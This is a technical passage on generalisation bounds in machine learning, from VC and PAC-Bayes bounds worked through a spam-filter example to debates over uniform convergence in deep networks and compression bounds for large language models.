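Suppose the filter computes a weighted sum of ten numerical features of a message and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold, where the weights and threshold are learned. The VC dimension of such linear classifiers is one more than the number of features, here 11. The proof is an exercise in *Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin, 2012). If we give every message an eleventh coordinate, always equal to 1, to carry the threshold, any twelve messages are vectors in eleven dimensions, so one of them is a weighted sum of the others. A linear classifier that flags the messages with positive weights in that sum, and doesn't flag those with negative weights, must also flag the dependent message. The class therefore cannot produce every labelling of the twelve.

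With 10,000 training examples, the 1971 bound needs the number of labellings of 20,000 points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to

$$m(20{,}000) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=0}^{11}\binom{20{,}000}{i} \;\approx\; 5\times 10^{39}, \qquad\text{with logarithm } 91.4.$$

At 95% confidence the other term is $\ln(4/0.05) = 4.4$, so the margin is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8}{10{,}000}\,(91.4 + 4.4)} \approx 0.28.$$

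If the filter mislabels 5% of its training mail, we can conclude only that its true error is very probably below 33%. With a million examples, the logarithm of the count rises to 142.1, but the margin falls to 3.4 percentage points.

For a single rule evaluated on a test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043 with 1,000 examples and 0.014 with 10,000, whatever the VC dimension. The 1971 bound needs about 610,000 training examples to reach the 0.043 margin. With 10,000 training examples, it gives a margin that a test set of 24 messages would match.

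Later bounds have better constants. The version that Devroye published in 1982, with its much larger ghost sample, is

$$\Pr[\Delta_S > \epsilon] \;\leq\; 4e^{4\epsilon + 4\epsilon^2}\, m(n^2)\, e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

| Method | Examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 bound | 10,000 for training | 0.28 |
| 1982 bound | 10,000 for training | 0.097 |
| 1971 bound | 1,000,000 for training | 0.034 |
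| 1982 bound | 1,000,000 for training | 0.012 |
| Test set | 1,000 held out | 0.043 |
| Test set | 10,000 held out | 0.014 |

### Exact intervals from a test set

The comparison so far flatters the uniform bound, because Hoeffding's inequality only approximates the binomial distribution, and a computer can use the distribution itself. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this exact method, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. If a finished rule makes $k$ errors on $m$ test examples, the upper limit on its true error is

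$$\max\big\{\,p : \Pr[\text{at most } k \text{ errors in } m \text{ trials with error rate } p] \geq \delta\,\big\}.$$

For any $p$ above this limit, the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is below $\delta$. When $k = 0$, the condition is $(1-p)^m \geq \delta$, and the limit is about $\ln(1/\delta)/m$. If a filter makes no errors on 1,000 test messages, its true error is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound gives 3.9%. With 20 errors in 1,000, the exact limit is 2.9% and Hoeffding's is 5.9%.

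The improvement is smaller at high error rates. In Langford's example, a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the exact interval for its true error runs from 0.30 to 0.47, and Hoeffding's runs from 0.26 to 0.50.

Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any rule whose true error is not too small, the bound fails on almost exactly a fraction $\delta$ of samples. It also avoids the faults of a common approximation, which treats the errors as normally distributed and reports the average plus or minus two standard deviations. On small test sets, the approximation can give error rates below 0 or above 1. After a perfect test score, its interval has zero width, which would mean the rule never makes errors.

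In *UML VII*, a blog post in a series on Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, Harth (2020) writes that the test-set bound is more general, much easier to prove and stronger than the uniform bound, but that it needs extra data and the uniform bound does not. Harth adds that the test-set guarantee no longer holds once someone uses the test result to switch to another rule.

Choosing among several models on the same test set still calls for a uniform bound, but only over a small class. Suppose a company trains 100 filters and keeps the one with the lowest error on the same 1,000 test messages. If all 100 were fixed before anyone looked at the test set, the union bound applies with $N = 100$, and the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.064. This is still far below the 0.28 for all linear classifiers, because 100 finished filters are a much smaller class to search.

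### Where the looseness comes from

Most of the 0.28 comes from the method of proof. The 1982 bound for the same class and the same quantity $\Delta_S$ is almost three times smaller, and even that bound contains an unnecessary logarithm. The best possible margin for the worst distribution is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.033 here, but the constant factor matters as much as the order. Devroye and colleagues give the example of a bound Alexander proved in 1984, which has the right order but is larger than the 1982 bound unless the sample has more than $2^{6144}$ examples.

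For a sample of 10,000, a distribution-free margin for this class must be at least 0.013. Suppose eleven messages that the linear classifiers shatter are equally likely, and a fair coin decides the label each time one arrives. Each message appears about 909 times in the sample, and ERM gives it whichever label was more common. On average, the resulting classifier's error is 0.013 below one half on the training data and exactly one half on new data. The 1971 bound is therefore at most about twenty times too large for the worst distribution, and the 1982 bound at most about seven times.

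Real mail is usually much kinder than coin flips, and a bound can take some account of this through the training error. For rules that make no training errors, the realisable bound in the form that Blumer and colleagues proved holds without any assumption about the labels, and for this class it gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{2}{10{,}000}\log_2\frac{2\,m(20{,}000)}{0.05} \approx 0.027.$$

So if the filter happens to fit all 10,000 examples, its true error is very probably below 2.7%, a figure ten times better than 0.28 from the same count of labellings. (A clean score on 10,000 held-out messages would give 0.03%.)

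The distribution of the inputs can also affect the bound, though often only slightly for linear classifiers. Devroye and colleagues note that the proof still works if the worst-case count $m$ is replaced by the expected number of labellings of the actual sample. But linear classifiers produce the same number of labellings on every set of points of a given size in general position (with no special alignments), so with continuous features a typical sample already reaches the worst-case count. Using the exact number instead of the Sauer–Shelah limit only reduces the margin from 0.277 to 0.267.

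If all ten features are instead yes-or-no questions, only 1,024 different messages exist, and the linear classifiers can label them in at most $e^{54.9}$ ways. The class is effectively finite, so the simple union bound applies and gives a margin of 0.054, a fifth of the margin from the more sophisticated theorem.

The remaining looseness comes from bounding $\Delta_S$, the largest deviation of any rule, when only the deviation of the rule that ERM returns matters. Training errors vary most for rules that are wrong about half the time. For a rule with true error $\theta$, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/m}$ (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). With 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 for a rule that is wrong half the time and 0.0014 for one with a true error of 2%. ERM would hardly ever return a rule that is wrong half the time when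 a good one is available, but the basic bound gives both the same margin.

The margin also doesn't depend on how simple the returned rule is. A commenter on the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* (Langford, 2005) imagines two neural networks, one with two hidden units and one with 100, that learn the same decision boundary and so make the same predictions. The VC bound gives the larger network a much wider margin. Langford replies that a union bound over a series of nested classes removes most of this difference, because a learner can then use the margin for the smallest class that contains the rule.

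### Loose for one problem, tight for another

Still, the uniform bound cannot always be replaced with a smaller one. Langford proves that even the plain union bound is nearly exact for some problems. Suppose each example has $N$ yes-or-no features, each a copy of the label with independent noise. The class has $N$ rules, each of which copies one feature. The noise level is set so that any one rule has probability exactly $\delta/N$ of making $k$ or fewer training errors, which would be misleadingly few.

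Since the features err independently, the samples that mislead about one rule barely overlap with those that mislead about another. With 1,000 rules and $\delta = 0.05$, the probability that at least one rule looks misleadingly good is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{0.05}{1{,}000}\Big)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.0488,$$

and the union bound allows 0.05. When it happens, ERM picks such a rule, because all the rules have the same true error and the one with the fewest training errors wins. If all 1,000 rules were identical, the test-set bound would apply to the training error as it stands, as Langford points out. The formula for the union bound is the same in both cases. It contains the sample size, the number of rules and the confidence, but not how much the rules resemble one another, and only such extra information can justify a smaller margin.

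A bound that is too loose to certify a filter can still show how the amount of data must grow with the class. Doubling the number of inputs from ten to twenty raises the VC dimension from 11 to 21. For a margin of 0.1, this increases the number of examples required from about 97,000 to 182,000 under the 1971 bound, and from about 9,400 to 18,600 under the 1982 bound. The two requirements differ about tenfold, but both nearly double when the number of inputs doubles.

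Practitioners sometimes keep the sample size proportional to the VC dimension but drop the bound's constant. Chan (2020), in lecture notes for engineers, calculates that a class of VC dimension 3 needs about 30,000 examples for a margin of error of 0.1 at 90% confidence. Chan calls this an overestimate and suggests ten times the VC dimension as a rule of thumb, or 30 examples. No theorem supports the factor of ten, and it will be too small for noisy problems. Even a test set of 30 examples would have a margin of error of 0.22 at the same confidence.

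### When using all the data pays

The best argument for estimating error from the training data is that examples set aside for testing cannot be used to train the rule. Langford notes that for some natural problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0.

Learning a parity rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a message is spam if it contains an odd number of words from a secret list, drawn from a dictionary of 1,000 words, and each dictionary word appears in half of all messages, independently of the others. Each labelled message then gives the learner one linear equation, modulo 2, about which words are on the list. With 1,010 messages, the learner can almost always solve for the list and classify every new message correctly. If it holds out a tenth of the messages for testing, the remaining 909 equations are too few to determine the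 1,000 unknowns. If the list was chosen at random, the learner can then do no better than guess on nearly all new messages.

The accuracy lost by holding out a test set is usually much smaller. *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) reports results for several dozen combinations of standard learning algorithms and data sets. On a large forest-cover data set, a decision tree trained on all the labelled data had an error of 5.45%, compared with 5.69% when a tenth of the data was held out for testing. For a support vector machine (a linear method with a wide margin) that recognised letters, the errors were 2.02% and 2.33%. The forest-cover test set also gave a tight bound on the error, with an exact upper limit of 5.91% at 99% confidence.

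When a data set is small, a held-out test set gives only a loose upper limit on a classifier's error. In a heart-disease data set of 270 patients, only about 24 were in the test set, and a classifier with an error near 20% had an upper limit of 50%. A decision tree that made no errors on about 50 test cases still had an upper limit of 8.8%.

A uniform bound can be a better choice than a held-out test set when the class is small enough. With 1,000 examples and a class of a million rules, the union bound gives a margin of 0.094 at 95% confidence. Holding out a fifth of the examples gives a test set of 200, with a margin of 0.096, and leaves fewer examples for training. At the same confidence level, the union bound on all the data gives a smaller margin than a test set of one fifth for any class of up to about 2.5 million rules, whatever the sample size.

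Even an infinite class can benefit if the rule that training returns is simple. In the *Occam's razor bound*, the learner assigns each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The union bound then gives rule $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the failure probability instead of an equal share. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

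If each rule has weight $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the number of bits needed to describe it, rules with shorter descriptions get narrower margins. Langford gives the "no rain" rule a weight of 0.1 in advance, and the rule makes 38 errors on 100 training days. The exact version of the bound puts its true error between 0.26 and 0.51, an interval slightly wider than the 0.30 to 0.47 from a separate test set of 100 days.

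Langford also tried this on decision trees for over a dozen standard data sets, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the algorithm made while building it. The bound was computed after training on all the data and compared with a bound from a test set of one fifth of the data. It was always below 1, and on some of the smaller data sets it was tighter than the test-set bound, perhaps because small samples lead to small trees with short descriptions. For support vector machines, a related *PAC-Bayes* bound was useful but not as tight as the bound from a test set of 30% of the data.

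### Choosing a model by its bound

Structural risk minimisation uses the bound to compare models, but an upper limit on the true error can be correct for every model and still rank them in the wrong order.

Suppose a company compares the ten-input filter with a simpler one that uses only two of the inputs, chosen in advance, and has VC dimension 3. Both train on the same 10,000 messages. The simpler filter has a training error of 15%, and the ten-input filter has a training error of 5%.

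| | Two inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 15% | 5% |
| True error (unknown to the company) | 15% | 6% |
| Upper limit from the 1971 bound | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Upper limit from the 1982 bound | 20.4% | 14.7% |

Both upper limits from the 1971 bound are correct, but a company that picks the filter with the lower limit will choose the one whose true error is more than twice the other's. The bound overstates the gap between training error and true error for both filters, and by more for the one from the larger class. A test set of 1,000 examples would very probably identify the better filter.

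In the discussion under *The State of Tight Bounds*, Balaji Krishnapuram reports that Matthias Seeger, who had developed bounds of this kind, found that as a function of a model's settings they often did not even have the same shape as the true error. Another commenter gave an extreme example. For any model with a parameter $\theta$, the statement "the error is at most $1 + \theta^2$" is true, but minimising this bound selects $\theta = 0$ whatever the data.

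Langford replied that minimising a bound goes wrong only to the extent that the bound is loose. Suppose an upper limit $B(h)$ is always above the true error but never by more than 0.01. If $h_B$ has the lowest limit and $h^*$ the lowest true error, then

$$L_D(h_B) \;\leq\; B(h_B) \;\leq\; B(h^*) \;\leq\; L_D(h^*) + 0.01.$$

The two-filter example fits this reply because the tighter 1982 bound ranks the filters correctly. Krishnapuram answered that a bound that overstates every model's error by the same 0.3 would rank the models perfectly, while a tighter bound that overstates some errors more than others might not. He concluded that tightness is not quite the right requirement. Langford agreed that a constant offset would be ideal but knew of no way to achieve one.

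Langford acknowledges in the tutorial that choosing the rule with the lowest bound improves the worst-case guarantee but not necessarily the true error. He adds that in many situations another criterion, such as training error alone, works better.

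## Can uniform convergence explain why neural networks generalise?

A test set shows how often a trained network is wrong, but not why it is wrong so rarely. Neural networks often have many more adjustable parameters than training examples, and many fit those examples perfectly, as the memorising filters do, yet they can do well on new data. Uniform convergence would explain this if the network belonged to a class small enough to keep every rule's true error close to its training error. To serve as an explanation, the bound need not be as tight as a test set's, but it should at least be small where the gap between the two errors is small and large where that gap is large.

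### Networks that fit random labels

The simplest class to try contains every function that a network can compute with some setting of its weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this class is far too large. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then trained the same networks again after replacing every label with a random one. The results below are for training without added regularisation.

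| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 14% | 0% | 90% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 24% | 0.2% | 90% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 49% | 0.7% | 89% |

With true labels, all three networks had zero training error. The images, their number and the class of functions were the same in both runs. For Inception, a bound that depends only on these things must allow the gap of 0.90 found with random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.14 found with true ones. Rademacher complexity cannot explain the smaller gap either, because it takes its largest value, 1, for any class that fits random labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm that does not depend on the labels.

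"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" also proves that a two-layer network with $2n + p$ parameters can give any labels to $n$ points with $p$ coordinates. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 colour values, that is about 103,000 parameters, and Inception has sixteen times as many.

Regularisation did not explain the small gap either. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images reduced Inception's test error from 14% to 11%, so most of its test accuracy did not depend on them. Inception could still fit the random labels with weight decay on.

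Even if training reaches only a small part of the class, that part is still too large for uniform convergence to explain generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this part includes the rules that memorise random labels, because the same training procedure found them in the experiment. For uniform convergence to work, the class has to depend on the data, leaving out rules that training would find only with other labels.

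### Bounds that grow with the training set

Several later bounds restrict the class by the size of the weights that training produces. For a network with $K$ layers of width $r$, two prominent ones have the form

$$\frac{B K\sqrt{r}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\times\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|\;\times\;\text{dist},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Here $B$ is the largest size of an input, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. The norm $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can stretch its input, and "dist" measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

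The bounds can grow with more data, despite the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on between 128 and 32,768 examples, stopping each time when the network classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, or about elevenfold over this range. But the weights moved further from their starting values on larger samples, and the product of the norms grew about in proportion to $n$. The bounds therefore rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, or about 43-fold, from a starting value already in the thousands or above.

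An older bound based on counting parameters, of order $Kr/\sqrt n$, falls from about 450 to 28 over the same range. It is also vacuous, but it does shrink as the training set grows. The norm-based bounds grew most when the network updated its weights after every example, and behaved better with larger batches. Their failure led Nagarajan and Kolter to ask whether any uniform convergence bound could explain why neural networks generalise.

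### A classifier that defeats every two-sided bound

To make the uniform convergence bound as tight as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest useful class of rules. They fixed one distribution, discarded a set of unlucky samples with total probability at most $\delta$, and kept only the rules that the algorithm returns on the remaining samples. A smaller class would omit rules that training may well return.

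Their main example is a linear classifier. Suppose each e-mail has one informative feature and a million meaningless ones, and record the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The informative feature is $x_1 = 2y/\sqrt n$. The meaningless features form a vector $x_2$ of independent Gaussian noise, with total squared length about 32. Starting from zero weights, one step of gradient descent adds up the training examples, each multiplied by its label:

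$$w_1 = \sum_i y_i x_{1,i} = 2\sqrt n, \qquad w_2 = \sum_i y_i x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier is right about an e-mail when $y(w_1x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. The informative feature always contributes $2\sqrt n \times 2/\sqrt n = 4$ to this score. A training e-mail's own noise is one of the terms in the sum $w_2$, which adds about 32 to its score. A new e-mail's noise is not in that sum, so with 1,000 training e-mails its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.

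If we reverse the sign of every meaningless feature in the training sample and leave the informative feature and the label unchanged, each reversed example matches its original with the wrong sign and loses about 32.

| E-mails | Informative feature | Noise features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 4 | about 32 | 0 |
| New e-mails | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 0.004% |
| Training sample with noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | 100% |

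Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample $S'$ is as likely as the original sample $S$. If the discarded samples have total probability 5%, then $S$ and $S'$ are both kept with probability at least 90%. For such a pair, the rule $h_S$ is in the class because $S$ was kept. The bound must also hold on $S'$, where $h_S$ has a true error near 0 and an observed error of 1. So the bound is close to 1, even though every rule in the class can have a true error near 0.

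In practice nobody will train on $S$ and then draw $S'$. This does not tighten a uniform bound, because the bound must exclude the same set of unlucky samples for every rule in the class, and here each rule has different unlucky samples. A norm-based bound fails for a simpler reason. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by $\sqrt n$, and that length grows as $\sqrt n$, so the bound stays at about 0.94 for every sample size, even before multiplying by constants.

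Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the usual way. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample with the same distribution, and the network misclassified all of these points. Its boundary separated the spheres well overall but bent slightly around each training point.

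They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple rule plus many such small distortions. The examples do not prove this for networks trained on real images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result also does not contradict the theorem that a binary class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still be unable to explain how one algorithm performs on one distribution.

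### Considering only rules that fit the data

The reversed sample is a strange counterexample because its observed error is far above the true error, while the worry with overfitting is that the observed error will be too low. A *one-sided* bound limits only $L_D(h) - L_S(h)$. In the e-mail example this difference is $-1$ on the reversed sample, so that sample doesn't force a one-sided bound to be large.

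Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument does not apply to one-sided bounds, but say that existing proof techniques control both directions. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that a good one-sided bound always exists when the algorithm works, because one can choose the class of rules with low true error. Explaining generalisation with such a bound would be circular without another way to show that the class contains only good rules.

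Zhou and colleagues studied this question in linear regression, where the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Their data have a few useful features and very many tiny "junk" features, and the target values include random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With enough junk features, many rules fit the training data exactly, and the learner picks the one with the shortest weight vector (the smallest norm). This rule uses the junk features to fit the noise in the training data. The junk features contribute almost nothing to predictions on new examples, so the true error tends to $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value.

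Because the training error is zero, the gap also tends to $\sigma^2$ rather than zero as the sample grows. A successful bound must therefore approach $\sigma^2$. Two-sided bounds cannot do this. In the simplest case, with no useful features, reversing the junk features makes the rule predict $-y$ where the value is $y$. Its squared error on the reversed sample is $(2y)^2$, which averages $4\sigma^2$, while its true error is about $\sigma^2$. The difference is $3\sigma^2$, three times the required value. If the class contains every rule whose norm is no larger than that of the chosen rule, the largest deviation tends to infinity.

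Their solution is to bound the true error only over rules that also fit the sample exactly:

$$\sup\big\{L_D(w) : \|w\| \leq B,\; L_S(w) = 0\big\}.$$

The reversal argument no longer works because the rule learned from $S$ does not fit $S'$. The idea of considering only rules that fit every example dates back to the 1963 argument from Moscow. In this regression problem, a small norm and a perfect fit together guarantee a low true error, but neither is enough alone.

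*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended this from norm balls to arbitrary classes. Its bound recovers the known result that the minimum-norm rule can succeed in such problems and gives a new one for rules that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. So uniform convergence can explain good performance despite a perfect fit to noisy data, at least in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Nobody has derived a comparable result for the deep networks that started the debate.

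### Replacing the network with a nearby rule

In the e-mail example, if we set all the weights on meaningless features to zero, the resulting classifier has a single parameter and an ordinary uniform bound works well. Nagarajan and Kolter noted this but argued that it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn such substitutions into a general method. For a trained rule $\hat h$ and a substitute, or *surrogate*, $g$, the expected gap splits into three parts:

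$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h)] = \mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat h) - L_D(g)] + \mathbb{E}[L_D(g) - L_S(g)] + \mathbb{E}[L_S(g) - L_S(\hat h)].$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, which is the surrogate's generalisation gap. Bounding the outer terms, which compare the two rules on new data and on the training data, requires other arguments.

Negrea and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training examples. Suppose each message has 40 yes-or-no features and the training set contains 1,000 messages. The classifier's true error is below one in a billion, but if we replace every training message with its opposite, it will almost certainly get them all wrong. As before, this makes any two-sided bound nearly vacuous. The surrogate discards the first 20 features of each training message and redraws them at random for each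 prediction. Its expected error on the opposite messages is only about one in a million, and the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is 0.7%.

The surrogate must depend on the sample, but not too much. A surrogate that was independent of the sample would satisfy uniform convergence trivially, and the equation above would only restate the gap it was supposed to explain.

Uniform convergence is part of the explanation this method provides. In the one-parameter e-mail example, the other part is the calculation that noise rarely changes the answer on new e-mails, which already shows directly that the original classifier has a low true error. The method would be more useful for a real network whose true error nobody can calculate, but it would then be much harder to find a suitable surrogate and prove that it is close to the original.

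### Bounds from compression

For a rule whose description takes $b$ bits, the one-sided Occam's razor bound has a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Applied to networks, this is a *compression bound*.

Unlike a bound on a whole class, a compression bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. To fit 50,000 random labels from ten categories, a network must contain nearly all the information in them, about 166,000 bits. The margin is then about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that is wrong on 90% of new examples. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, but a margin of 0.2 would require one of about 720 bytes. Inception has 1.65 million parameters, and at four bits per parameter the margin would be 6.8.

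*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this by replacing the single rule with a probability distribution $Q$ over rules. The learner chooses a prior distribution $P$ before seeing the data and $Q$ afterwards, and draws a rule from $Q$ for each prediction. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$L_D(Q) \leq L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

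where $L_D(Q)$ and $L_S(Q)$ are averages over rules drawn from $Q$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one rule $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, the quantity in the Occam bound.

Randomness can make the bound much smaller. Suppose $P$ spreads a weight evenly over an interval. Confining that weight to half the interval adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, to the divergence, while confining it to a thousandth of the interval adds 6.9. So if a network still works when random noise is added to its weights, the learner can use a broad $Q$ and keep the divergence smaller. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. However, the guarantee applied only to the randomised network, and Nagarajan and Kolter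 suspect that such modifications work by suppressing the small distortions that make uniform convergence fail.

The choice of prior can matter even for a short prompt to a language model. There are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the prior gives them all equal probability, the margin with 1,000 examples is 0.33 at 95% confidence. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors for this problem. If a prior gives the tokens of the chosen prompt an average probability of 1 in 20, for example, the margin falls to 0.18.

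### Bounds for large language models

A language model predicts the next token in a text. Its loss on a token, measured in *nats*, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

The tokens in a document depend on one another, so the compression bound above applies only if each whole document counts as one example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than they have training documents. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by counting documents, but had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their predictions. They then counted tokens instead. The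 token-level bounds limit the expected loss when each training token is redrawn given the text before it, and do not directly cover predictions in new documents.

Finzi and colleagues sharpened the token-level bound by using the variation of the loss. Let $T$ be the number of training tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary, and $C \approx b\ln 2/T$ the length of the model's description per token. Their bound has the form

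$$\text{expected loss} \;\leq\; \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt C + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies, and $\sqrt{2C}$ comes from mixing in a little uniform guessing so that no single loss is too large. The quantisation gap is the extra loss from storing each parameter in only a few bits. In the worked example, the model has 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing, and stores each parameter in three bits. The added terms come to about 1.8 nats, so with a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, well below 11. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

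On the Pythia family of models, the bound fell as the models grew. The number of tokens per parameter stayed the same, but the larger models' losses varied less and quantisation degraded them less. The largest term, $C\ln V$, did not shrink, because the method used four bits per parameter at every size.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a model without listing its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training data using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A "teacher" trained on real data selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. The description records only which candidate the teacher selected at each step, so anyone who has it can repeat the student's training. If $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's distributions at step $t$, the length in bits is roughly

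$$b \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

A step takes few bits when the two models already agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the total is close to one bit per parameter. Using one bit per parameter instead of four reduces $C\ln V$ from about 1.5 to 0.4 nats.

These bounds also follow the behaviour of real models more closely than parameter counts do. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, both the bounds and test loss improve as the model gets larger. When a model trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss keeps falling but the length of its description rises faster, so the bound is lowest after about one pass and then predicts gradual overfitting. In models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the description length per parameter falls as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the bound on the gap between training and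 test loss will tend to zero.

Like the other bounds for surrogates, this guarantee covers the student, an imperfect copy of the model its owner would use. Compression bounds now also extend to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives bounds for models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and counts only the description of the change from the pretrained model.

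### Do bounds predict which networks generalise?

A bound could be numerically vacuous and still identify what makes one network generalise better than another. Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training over 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and comparing their generalisation gaps with more than 40 bounds and other measures. Several norm-based measures did badly, and some ranked networks in the wrong order. Measures based on how much perturbing the weights raises the loss did better. Later that year, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averaging over many comparisons can hide a measure's failures, and that a good measure should work in each kind of experiment separately.

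Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a class can fit the data in many ways, no bound that depends only on the training data and the learned rule can be close to the true error for every distribution and every algorithm. Suppose a class can produce every labelling of a million messages, and a filter from that class fits the 1,000 that the learner has seen. The filter may be right about all the others, or their labels may be unrelated to its answers, in which case it is wrong about half of them. The bound is the same in both cases because the sample and the filter are the same, so if it is high enough for the second case, it is far too high for the first. This limit also applies to compression bounds, which are tight only for the few rules that have short descriptions.

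A bound can also use knowledge of the training algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues found that if an algorithm does well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. Bounds could still be tight on the kinds of data people actually have. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider it still unclear whether explanations based on small classes apply to practical networks. They cite Jiang's and Gastpar's work as evidence against this and the compression bounds for language models as evidence for it.

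### The right answer to a worst-case question

In the blog post *VC Theory Overview*, Skalse argues that the theorems of VC theory hold for neural networks as they do for any other class, though people sometimes conclude that the theory does not apply to them. Most networks have a finite VC dimension, so the usual upper and lower bounds on sample size apply to them and are correct for the worst case. But Skalse argues that the labellings that require so much data hardly ever occur in practice.

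The theory also cannot distinguish a good training method from a bad one, because it allows the target to be any function in the class. Every rule that fits the data is then about equally safe, so preferring some rules over others gains almost nothing. Skalse proposes putting a probability distribution on the targets and asking how much data a network needs to learn a typical one, but knows of no work that has done this.

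PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior for a different purpose, and they remain valid, though loose, if the prior is a poor guide to the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are compressible under the prior, which depends on the data. The classical theory needs no such assumption to guarantee a small gap between training error and true error for a small class of rules. For networks, we still need to explain why real images and text lead to rules with short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

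## What does cross-validation estimate, and how accurately?

People who train a spam filter usually test it on held-out mail, or use cross-validation when mail is scarce. They rarely compute a uniform bound for it. The accuracy of cross-validation depends mostly on how the learning algorithm responds to small changes in its training data, and much less on the class of rules it searches.

### The formula and its two targets

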